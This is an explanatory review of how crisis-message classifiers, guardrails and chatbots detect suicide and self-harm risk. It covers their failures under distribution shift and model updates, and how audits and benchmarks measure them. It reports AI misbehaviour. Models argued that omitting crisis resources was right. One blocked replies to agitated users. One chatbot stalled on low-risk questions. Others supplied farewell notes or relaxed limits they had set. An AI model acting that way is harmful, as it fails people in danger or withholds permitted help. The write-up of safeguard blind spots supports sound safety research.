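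A detector can also combine scores. Arora and colleagues suggest using confidence and perplexity together, because each detects changes that the other misses. Li and colleagues added a feature score to softmax confidence, which improved detection of pictures of textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on the other two foreign collections. Of the three messages above, a combination that included perplexity should catch the misspelled one and might catch the coded one, but it could not catch the calm one, which looks ordinary by every measure.

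Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether detection is the right goal. When only the form of the input changes and the correct label stays the same, they think it is often better for the model to generalise, meaning to classify the new input correctly. This can conflict with detection, because a classifier that generalises well treats "wnat to be alvie" much like the correct spelling, so its features and confidence should give little sign that the message is unusual.

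For misspellings and dialects, training the classifier to generalise seems better than training a detector to catch unusual messages. A helpline with enough Scots messages to train a detector could instead have people label them and train the classifier on them. The classifier would then flag messages from Scots speakers in danger as crises, and Scots speakers asking about an appointment would not have to wait for a reviewer.

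Arora and colleagues argue for detection where mistakes are especially harmful, as in healthcare, because developers cannot obtain examples of everything a system will receive. A crisis line fits that description. But the reviewer calculation shows how much work detection creates for reviewers when used as a general safeguard, and detection offers almost no protection to people who write calmly in ordinary words.

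No machine-learning preprint appears to test an out-of-distribution detector on crisis messages, though a clinical journal may have published such a test. The closest work is *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), which used essays, letters and social media posts to detect depression and anxiety. It measured how well uncertainty scores identified texts a model was likely to get wrong, which is a different task from finding crisis messages unlike the training data. A direct test would count how many of a classifier's missed crisis messages the detector flagged, and how many harmless messages reviewers would have to read to find them.

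## Evidence from content moderation and chatbot guardrails

Researchers have tested classifiers that detect hateful, toxic and other harmful text under many kinds of distribution shift. These classifiers work much like crisis classifiers, and the messages they detect are also rare in ordinary traffic. Some of the causes of their errors probably apply to crisis classifiers too, but their error rates do not, because people attacking others write differently from people in danger.

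### From written test cases to a day of tweets

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, each testing one ability, such as recognising a threat. One version of BERT, fine-tuned on tweets, recognised 89% to 91% of explicitly hateful statements but only 71% of implicit ones. It also flagged 87% of the harmless sentences that negated a hateful statement. Crisis Text Line's original word list similarly flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal.

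Other researchers labelled Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, for attacks on particular identity groups to count errors separately for each group. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) recount in *DriftGuard* that overall scores can hide failures on some groups, and that classifiers can flag harmless text because of its dialect.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, tested hate speech classifiers on random samples of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets, and only 0.7% were hateful. The researchers measured average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the tweets.

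Much of this gap arises because hateful texts are much rarer in the tweets than in HateCheck. A classifier that scored texts at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful texts, which is 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in the tweets. But the classifiers also confused hate with other offensive language, which made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. A classifier on a crisis line could similarly mistake jokes about dying for crisis messages.

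A helpline could copy this design, but it would need a very large sample. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 tweets for each language or country. If 0.15% of a helpline's messages came from people in crisis, a sample that size would contain about 30 of them, too few to measure sensitivity to indirect messages.

### A self-harm detector moves from Reddit to chatbot logs

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) ran the test closest to crisis detection. They trained a BERT-based detector on posts from r/SuicideWatch and a forum for teenagers. They tested it on new posts from the same forums, on machine-written paraphrases of those posts, and on 20,000 prompts and replies from a company's chatbot logs.

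| Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 96.03% | 98.23% | 97.15% |
| The same posts, paraphrased | 69.85% | 98.13% | 84.23% |
| Chatbot logs | 35.96% | 99.63% | 99.35% |

The percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 log entries concerned self-harm. The detector found 32 of them and raised about 74 false alarms. Its accuracy was very high, but slightly lower than that of a program that never flagged anything.

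Zhang and Ren attribute the drop on paraphrases to differences between human and machine writing, because nearly all the pairs had similarity scores that indicated close meaning. But one of their example paraphrases leaves out the writer's sentence about feeling alone, so some paraphrases may have lost evidence of distress. The definition of the category also changed for the logs. The training labels depended on which forum a post came from, whereas five annotators judged what each log entry said. Zhang and Ren kept only the entries on which all five agreed, which probably removed many that only hinted at distress.

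They then retrained the detector with harmless log entries that it had wrongly flagged. Sensitivity on the logs rose to 93%, and positive predictive value rose from 30% to 82%. Such a large rise in sensitivity is surprising because the added examples were all harmless. Perhaps the detector had relied on the style of the two forums, and the new examples made it rely more on content. Because these examples came from the same logs as the test, the result is evidence that developers can adapt a detector to a source they know, but not that the retrained detector would work on a new source.

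People write the messages a helpline receives, so the paraphrase result matters mainly for guardrails that screen a chatbot's replies. The log result is a more direct warning to any company that puts a forum-trained classifier into a chatbot.

Some guardrails lose much less performance on data from a new source. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that uses an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained a version on each of three collections of prompts and tested every version on all three. On each collection's test set, the versions trained on the other collections had F1 scores 6 to 15 percentage points below the version trained on that collection. All three collections contain prompts with safety labels, so the task changed less than it did when Zhang and Ren moved from forum posts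 to chatbot logs.

### Why validation did not reveal the drop

Developers usually compare versions of a classifier on a validation set, a portion of their labelled data that they hold back, but the results can badly mislead them. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) gives an example from PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions. One of the 2026 tasks was to judge whether an AI model's written reasoning about a request was safe. Condrey fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test.

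The training texts were in one language and were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test texts covered more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters. Because the validation texts resembled the training texts, shortcuts that worked in training also worked in validation.

In a related task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, one feature detected a "Final Answer" heading that a particular AI model uses. The heading appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts, so the feature would have looked extremely useful in validation but contributed nothing on the test. Condrey's first classifier for this task scored 0.97 in validation and 0.69 on the test. A later version, which dropped five such features and added seven measures of vocabulary, had a more realistic validation score of 0.886 but still scored 0.69 on the test.

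Condrey calls this the "validation illusion" and writes that the safety classifier with the best validation score had the worst test score, but in the paper's table two simpler methods scored lower on the test, at 0.362 and 0.350. Choosing by validation score would still have been a mistake, because a word-counting classifier scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa in validation (0.793) but higher on the test (0.500).

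Validating a crisis classifier on another service's messages would avoid much of the overestimate of its performance. Performance might well drop less than Condrey reported, because few helplines would see message length, language and subject all change so much at once.

### When an update breaks the threshold

A guardrail can also fail when the messages stay the same but the model behind it changes. Some guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of the text. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

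In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, or about 141,000 extra false alarms per million harmless messages. Yet no AUROC in these comparisons changed by more than 0.0058. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged, even though many harmless prompts may then cross the threshold.

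A crisis service would notice thousands of extra flags within hours, but it might not notice a fall in scores, because reviewers would receive fewer messages while the classifier missed more crises. Shire and Kim found that rescoring stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. To check sensitivity, a service would also need to rescore stored crisis messages, including indirect ones.

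*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports much worse damage from simulated updates. Safety classifiers failed abruptly when the researchers altered the numerical representations of texts by 1% to 2%, and they predict that real updates would do even more harm. Shire and Kim's results count against that prediction, at least for their probes, because real updates barely affected how well the probes ranked prompts.

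### Detecting that a whole stream has changed

An out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar a single message is, while a stream monitor compares many recent messages with an earlier batch. The monitor can detect a shift even when every message is familiar, such as when messages about exams become twice as common in May. It would miss one person writing in a private code, because a single message barely changes the stream. A stream monitor can therefore prompt a service to check its classifier, but it cannot identify which message someone needs to read.

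Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only a classifier's scores. In one version it works as follows:

1. Store the scores of the first 100 messages as a reference.
2. Keep the scores of the latest 100 messages, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. For every possible score *s*, calculate *F*(*s*), the share of messages that score *s* or lower, in both groups. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two: *D* = max over *s* of |*F*_recent(*s*) − *F*_reference(*s*)|.
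4. Raise an alarm if *D* exceeds a threshold. To set it, Leong ran 50 streams without any shift, recorded the highest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile.

If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, *D* is at least 0.30.

Leong ran the monitor on four safety classifiers. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, most of them harmful, such as paraphrased requests or requests in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 messages after the change. Across windows of 100 and 200, the average delay ranged from about 24 messages (for one classifier on known attempts to get round chatbots' rules) to 94 (for another on Singlish). All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, but Leong counted only 86.8% as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before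 the change or also went off on a matching stream with no change.

In these streams, all the messages changed at once, which is the easiest kind of shift to detect. In a simulation where only some messages changed, the monitor raised an alarm in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of messages had changed. Methods that add up small differences over time could match that rate when only 4% had changed, but they took more than 900 messages to raise an alarm.

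Changes in how people express a crisis would be far harder to detect. Suppose that 0.15% of messages express a crisis and that their writers all switch from explicit statements to hints, while everyone else writes as before. The true difference between the old and new score distributions would be at most 0.0015, the share of messages that changed. One of Leong's alarm thresholds was 0.292. For a difference of 0.0015 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the window would need about 800,000 messages, even if the service knew the old distribution perfectly.

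The monitor can also flag harmless prompts that differ from those used to set its threshold. Leong set the threshold on harmless prompts from one source, then applied it to a mixture of five sources. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

Leong warns that an alarm shows that the scores have changed, not that accuracy has fallen. Shire and Kim's results support this. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm in nearly half of the cases where an update had neither doubled nor halved the false-alarm rate. Estimating that rate directly from stored harmless prompts detected 92% of the damaging changes and raised an alarm in only 10% of the other cases.

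### Widening the prediction after an alarm

Leong also tested what a system could do once the alarm has gone off. Conformal prediction gives each message a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. It starts with labelled calibration examples and calculates a nonconformity score for each:

nonconformity = 1 − the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

It then finds a cut-off *q* so that about 90% of these scores are at or below *q*. For a new message, the set includes every label whose nonconformity is at most *q*. If the set contains exactly one label, the system uses that label. Otherwise, it abstains.

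Suppose *q* is 0.3 and a message has a crisis probability of 0.2. The nonconformity is 0.2 for "other" and 0.8 for "crisis", so only "other" goes into the set and the system treats the message as harmless. If *q* rises to 0.85, both labels go in and the system abstains.

Coverage is the share of messages whose correct label is in the set. It should average at least 90% if new messages come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, but a shift removes that guarantee. Leong's system is meant to restore it by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic and recalculating *q*. The table shows coverage for two kinds of new prompt: paraphrased requests, and attempts to bypass chatbots' rules taken from public collections. The figures after the shift are calculated from the losses and gains Leong reports.

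| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, reweighted | Public collections | Public collections, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

Reweighting restored coverage to 90% in only one of these eight cases. To estimate the weights, the system trains a simple model to tell old messages from new ones using hundreds or thousands of features per message. With so many features and only a few hundred examples, that model separated the two groups perfectly for three of the classifiers. Every calibration example then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. Reducing the features to 32 raised coverage on the public collections to 88.5% for Llama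 Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

A system with high coverage is not necessarily useful. One that puts both labels in every set has perfect coverage but abstains on everything. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so both the wording and the label changed between them.

The rarity of crises creates another problem. If they make up 0.15% of messages, a system could leave the label "crisis" out of the prediction set for every one of them and still have 99.85% coverage. A crisis service could calibrate crisis messages separately, but it would need enough labelled examples of the unusual ones.

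### Harm that changes while the whole looks stable

Xin and colleagues designed DriftGuard to find shifts that affect only a small part of the traffic. It compares the overall mix of short letter sequences in old and new comments, but it also tracks attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. A warning from any one of these monitors triggers an update.

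Researchers trained a classifier on earlier Civil Comments data and tested it on comments from 2017. The overall text distance was 0.0775, far below the alarm level of 0.30. Two other monitors did raise alarms, because the share of comments attacking an identity group rose by 3.25 percentage points and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.23 points.

This fits the calculation for crisis messages, but the contrast depends partly on the alarm levels the researchers chose. In a second experiment, they moved a classifier to a different dataset, where it missed 29% of toxic comments. The overall distance was 0.2796, still too low to trigger the alarm. A lower alarm level would have detected that shift and might have detected the first one too.

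The monitor for missed comments also needs correct labels for comments that the classifier did not flag. About half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic, so labeling a modest number of comments would find many toxic ones. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a helpline would have to label about 67,000 random messages to find 100 crises. The helpline could more easily track the number of flags by language or age group, although a fall in flags could mean fewer crises or more missed ones.

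After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, mostly ones the classifier got wrong or nearly got wrong. Sensitivity on Civil Comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% after retraining on a random selection balanced between toxic and harmless comments. But the 85.0% figure conflicts with the reported share of missed comments, which implies a sensitivity of about 90% and would make random selection the better method. The second experiment has the same inconsistency. Retraining on recent examples probably helped, but the paper does not establish that selecting difficult ones helped more than selecting at random.

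### Predicting a guardrail's errors

Privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the messages that a guardrail screens. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second model could estimate which of a guardrail's decisions were wrong. They used 13 datasets, mainly of harmful requests and attempts to manipulate AI systems. For each test, they held out one dataset and gave the second model labelled examples only from the others.

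The three guardrails that Faulkner and colleagues studied made the right decision 58% to 69% of the time. The best second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten examples, correctly judged whether a decision was right 79% to 84% of the time. Smaller models that produced probabilities were useful for ranking decisions from most to least reliable, but their confidence differed from their accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking and abstention, not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

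With the best rankings, the system could accept only 24% to 36% of the guardrails' decisions while keeping the error rate at or below 10%, and it had to abstain on the rest. A service with a million messages would have to send at least 640,000 elsewhere. Because crises are rare, a 10% error rate would be a poor target for a crisis line. It would make more sense to rank the unflagged messages by how likely each is to be a missed crisis and have staff review the most likely ones first.

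With only two labels, however, predicting an error is the same task as classifying the message. If the guardrail decides "no crisis", it is wrong exactly when the message is a crisis message. GPT-5.4 may therefore have succeeded only because it classified these texts better than the guardrails did. Whether a second model would find the crisis messages that a first one missed depends on how well it understands hints, which none of the 13 datasets was designed to test.

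## Whether large language models read unusual messages better

A chatbot's language model may recognise crisis messages that a separate classifier misses. The model's pretraining covers far more ways of writing than any labelled dataset, it receives the earlier conversation along with the latest message, and it can ask what the writer meant. But recognising a crisis is only useful if the chatbot also responds well, and many tests score only the response.

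### An audit of real conversations

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI. Its language model is meant to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-injury and direct the user to a crisis line. A separate classifier checks the user's messages at the same time, without access to the chatbot's replies. In the classifier, one model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then confirms or rejects each flag. If it confirms one, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

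Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined how often both safeguards failed in real use. They sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Another language model, the judge, checked each conversation four times for possible signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

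| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, given crisis resources by the chatbot | 42 | 35 |

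The researchers set a stricter threshold for December because the September one had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reading.

In total, the psychologists confirmed 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but did not offer a helpline. In the third, it calmed the user without mentioning resources, although the user had received some a week earlier.

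The paper does not report the classifier's sensitivity, but its counts imply a sensitivity of at most 85%. That figure assumes that all 456 of the flagged conversations the classifier detected were genuine, which would mean it caught 456 of 536. The psychologists did not check those 456, so the true figure is probably lower.

A second part of the study suggests that the share of crises the classifier caught could be much lower. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without knowing what any of the programs had decided, and found six crises, or 1%. At that rate, the 20,000 conversations would contain about 200 crises. Since the classifier missed at least 80, it would have caught at most 120, or 60%. An estimate based on six crises is very rough, but even at the top of its 95% range, about 2.2%, there would be about 430 crises, and the classifier would have caught no more than about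 81%.

### The user with a private code

One Ash user described a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag these messages because they did not mention suicide or self-harm. The chatbot recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

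Ash could do this because the user had explained the code. If two friends had agreed on it elsewhere, as in the earlier example of "orange", the chatbot would have had little more information than the classifier. The case is good evidence that context helps, but it does not show that language models can work out unexplained codes. It is also a single example that the researchers chose to describe, so it cannot show how often a chatbot would succeed.

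Context can help a small classifier too, as it did in Qadir and colleagues' study of Instagram conversations. Researchers could test how much of Ash's advantage comes from context rather than from a more capable model by giving the same language model each message with and without the earlier conversation.

### How much the audit can rule out

The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six of the crises in the random sample. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that the two safeguards together fail in at most about 0.5% of conversations, at 95% confidence. But only 1% of the conversations contained a crisis, so a chatbot that missed half of all crises would also fail in 0.5% of conversations. For the crises themselves, six successes out of six are consistent with a true miss rate as high as 46%.

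The paper's other main failure rate, 0.38%, should also be read with care because it divides the three failures by all 800 conversations the judge flagged, including 264 that the psychologists found to contain no crisis. Among the 80 crises that the classifier missed, the chatbot's failure rate was 3.75%.

The larger part of the audit also depends on the judge, a language model reading the same text as the chatbot. Only the random sample of 600 could have revealed a hint too faint for the classifier, the chatbot and the judge, and no reader could have found a crisis the user never hinted at.

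Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The conversations came only from people who had agreed to share them, and these people may be more open than other users. The audit counted any response that included crisis resources as successful, whatever else the chatbot wrote. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that checking for helpline text can be misleading, because a good clinical response may not follow a standard crisis script.

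Caution also has drawbacks, which the audit did not measure. In a separate test, Ash directly answered only about 5% of very-low-risk questions about suicide, such as requests for statistics, while three GPT-5 models always answered them. Some users may be glad to be asked why they want to know, but a student writing an essay would probably find it tiresome.

### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

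*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, scores recognition and response separately. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, and gave each a weight. Three language models judged 25 chatbots' replies by majority vote.

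The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis and 70.3% of those for directing the user to help, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The models rarely moralised or wrote anything harmful.

In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it failed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described this result, the paper's most widely reported, as chatbots frequently failing to refer users to resources. The paper's finding is narrower, because a reply could name a crisis line and still fail by leaving out another step the clinician wanted.

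The researchers examined 200 of these failures. In 94.5%, the model had offered some route to human help during the conversation, and in 82% it did so in the final reply, the only one that counted towards the score. In the remaining 5.5%, it offered none. If the sample is representative, models offered no route to help in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised, far less than the 35.3% scored as failures.

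Models met every recognition criterion in about 68% of the scored conversations that had both kinds of criteria, so recognition was less complete than the headline suggests. But a model that failed a recognition criterion may still have recognised the crisis. Clinicians agreed with each other least on these criteria, partly because it was unclear whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition in other ways. A model may also recognise distress without showing it in its reply.

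Another experiment suggests that models often omit things for reasons other than ability. The researchers paired replies that failed a criterion with replies that met it. A model could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when given it, but often chose the other reply when simply asked which was better. Such cases accounted for 85% of the lost weight, while cases where the model could not tell the two replies apart accounted for 4%. In many cases the models generated arguments that leaving out the resources was right. Clinicians might sometimes agree, and Rein and colleagues leave open who is correct.

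The scores also partly reflect the length of the replies. The median reply was 320 words across all the models but 747 for the leading model, which may be more than a person in crisis will read. Adjusting for length moved that model from first place to seventh.

DistressBench resembles VERA-MH, a benchmark in which chatbots talk with clinician-designed simulations of people in crisis. VERA-MH applies one set of scoring rules to every conversation, while DistressBench has a separate set for each. Rein and colleagues cite a working paper by several VERA-MH researchers that also found models were better at recognising crises than at acting on them. That study used different conversations, scoring rules and judges, so the imbalance is unlikely to come only from how Scale AI wrote its criteria.

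The models' overall scores were no lower on conversations that expressed only a general unhappiness (71.6%) than on those that named a method or target (70.7%). This is encouraging, but the scores also measure everything else a reply should do, so they cannot show whether the models recognised both kinds of conversation equally well.

### Emergencies without the usual signs

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could judge how urgently someone needed care. They used 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. A language model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. For each trial, another model turned a case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, including every fact needed to judge the urgency.

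The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Their responses often mentioned that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe. The reason they gave for the lower rating was that a standard emergency sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence, was missing. A classifier trained on explicit messages can make a similar mistake.

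Each chatbot also rated its own confidence, and the rating was high for all 23 of these errors. A system that sent only low-confidence decisions to a person would have caught none of them.

The other 763 of the 786 wrong ratings were too urgent, and the chatbots classified almost half of the cases that needed care within two days as immediate emergencies. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate urgency more. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order, so much of the difference between them comes from where they set the thresholds between urgency levels.

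The test probably makes recognition look easier than it is. The messages had a median length of 564 words and left out nothing important, whereas a person hinting at a crisis may write ten words and omit the most important fact. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the classifiers and instructions that surround a consumer product. Two authors work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant, and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft also paid for the clinicians' ratings.

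Models did worse in tests with less obvious signals. Mpathic, a company that tests AI models for developers, had 50 clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each with 10 to 15 turns. It also tested models on signs of eating disorders presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases and missed more of the subtle signs of eating disorders. GeekWire reports that they often recognised distress but did not respond as well as a clinician would expect.

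People in danger also ask chatbots for help with tasks. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributed this to poor detection.

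Poor detection can't be the whole explanation, because some replies urged the user to seek support and then supplied the material anyway. A test that only checked whether the reply mentioned a helpline would count these as successes.

### From a single message to a whole conversation

Anthropic tests its models on single messages and on longer conversations. In the longer tests, another Claude model plays a user whose persona, aims and tactics Anthropic's experts have specified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the results below for suicide and self-harm. In the tests through the API, the service developers use, the model had no added instructions. On claude.ai, the consumer service, it had Anthropic's standing instructions, or system prompt.

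| Model | Single messages, API | Single messages, claude.ai | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

A reply to a single message passes if it does not facilitate harm, but a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being appropriate, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The drop from 99.3% to 60% therefore does not prove that the model understands people less well as a conversation goes on.

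The difference between the API and claude.ai is more informative, because instructions alone raised the same model's result from 60% to 94%. Most of the API failures were therefore probably failures to respond the way Anthropic wanted, since a system prompt cannot make a model understand hints if it lacks that ability. It could, however, make the model look for hints more actively. The improvement did not come from refusing everything, because on claude.ai the model refused only 0.45% of harmless single messages on the same subjects.

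Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than Claude Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, which is often the best response to an ambiguous message. But it sometimes implied that self-harm was an effective way to cope, even while discouraging it. With other kinds of harmful request, the reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, or later relaxed a limit it had set. A model that receives the whole conversation may still fail to act on the earlier part.

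Newer models do not always do better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised the company for reporting such declines below a reassuring summary, and noted similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so the results in the table are not for the company's newest model.

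DistressBench also found lower scores for conversations with several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%). The longer tasks may have been harder or had more demanding criteria, so the researchers do not conclude that models get worse as conversations continue. They tried to measure the change turn by turn, but the clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed little more than they would by chance. In a separate test, a small Gemini model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of 20 conversations, each with about 40 exchanges. The testers were trying to make it break the rules, and they tested no other model.

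OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes meant to help ChatGPT take account of earlier signs of serious risk, including signs from other conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts one day, a request the next day that looks ordinary by itself might then prompt a more careful reply.

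A summary of an earlier conversation could help with the calm, ordinary messages that no out-of-distribution detector can catch. A note about returned library books looks harmless by itself, but a summary of yesterday's conversation could prompt the chatbot to ask about it. This works only if the summarising model detected a warning sign in the first conversation. If the person only hinted and the model missed the hints, there would be no summary to use.

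OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of cases without a safe response, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. Even if OpenAI had given the rates, they would not apply to ordinary use, because it designed the test cases to be difficult.

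The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and the lower score suggests that some contained mistakes. A summary that wrongly mentions suicidal thoughts could make the chatbot treat an ordinary request with suspicion, and the user might not know why. OpenAI found that responses in everyday chats remained broadly comparable, but such mistakes might be too rare to affect that result.

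### When two layers miss the same message

Ash combines a classifier with a chatbot that can recognise crises itself, and either one can give the user crisis resources. A crisis goes unanswered only if both fail:

probability that both miss = probability that the classifier misses × probability that the chatbot misses when the classifier has missed.

The chance that the chatbot misses a message the classifier has also missed matters more than the chatbot's average performance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 crisis messages, the classifier misses 150 and the chatbot misses 100. If their errors are unrelated, about 15 messages get past both. If the classifier also misses every message that the chatbot misses, 100 get past both, and adding the classifier catches no additional messages.

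In the Ash audit, the chatbot failed in 3 of the 80 crises that the classifier had missed, so the second layer added a great deal. But the psychologists did not check the chatbot's replies in the conversations that the classifier had detected. Without the chatbot's failure rate in those conversations, the audit cannot show whether the two layers tend to fail together.

How the models are combined also affects how many crises are caught. Ash's classifier runs two models in sequence, and a message triggers the banner only if both flag it. If the first flagged 95% of crisis messages and the second confirmed 90% of those, the classifier would catch 85.5%. A second model used to remove false alarms may remove some crisis messages too. One that can raise its own alarm can catch crises the first missed without losing any the first caught, but it also adds false alarms. In the random sample, the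 judge flagged 11 conversations, of which 6 were genuine.

Two layers are likely to fail together when they depend on the same information. Neither can recognise a calm message from someone who has given no earlier sign of danger, or a code that nobody has explained. Layers can also tend to judge messages in the same way. In the triage test, the uncertainty around the 5.5% miss rate was more than twice as large as it would have been if the 23 errors were unrelated, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain kinds of case, certain chatbots or both. If they were concentrated in certain kinds of case, a second chatbot would often make the same mistake.

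One layer can also interfere with another. In DistressBench, one model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because a filter had blocked it. The filter acted on 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but on only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Some agitated people would therefore have received no reply, even if the underlying model could have helped them. Rein and colleagues point out that a test which only checked for harmful replies would count each missing reply as a pass.

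A second layer helps most when it has information the first lacks. Ash's chatbot, for example, had the private code, and a safety summary can give ChatGPT information from an earlier conversation. Running two similar models on the same message is less promising, although it may still catch errors caused by chance or a badly chosen threshold. Researchers should record each layer separately, which the ChatGPT Health test did not do. It counted banners but not any help in the chatbot's replies.

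A company could measure the overlap by having clinicians read randomly chosen conversations and record which layers reacted in each crisis. At the 1% rate found among Ash users, they would need to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 crises. If at least one layer had reacted in all 100, the company could be 95% confident that the two layers together miss no more than about 3% of the crises that clinicians can recognise from the text.
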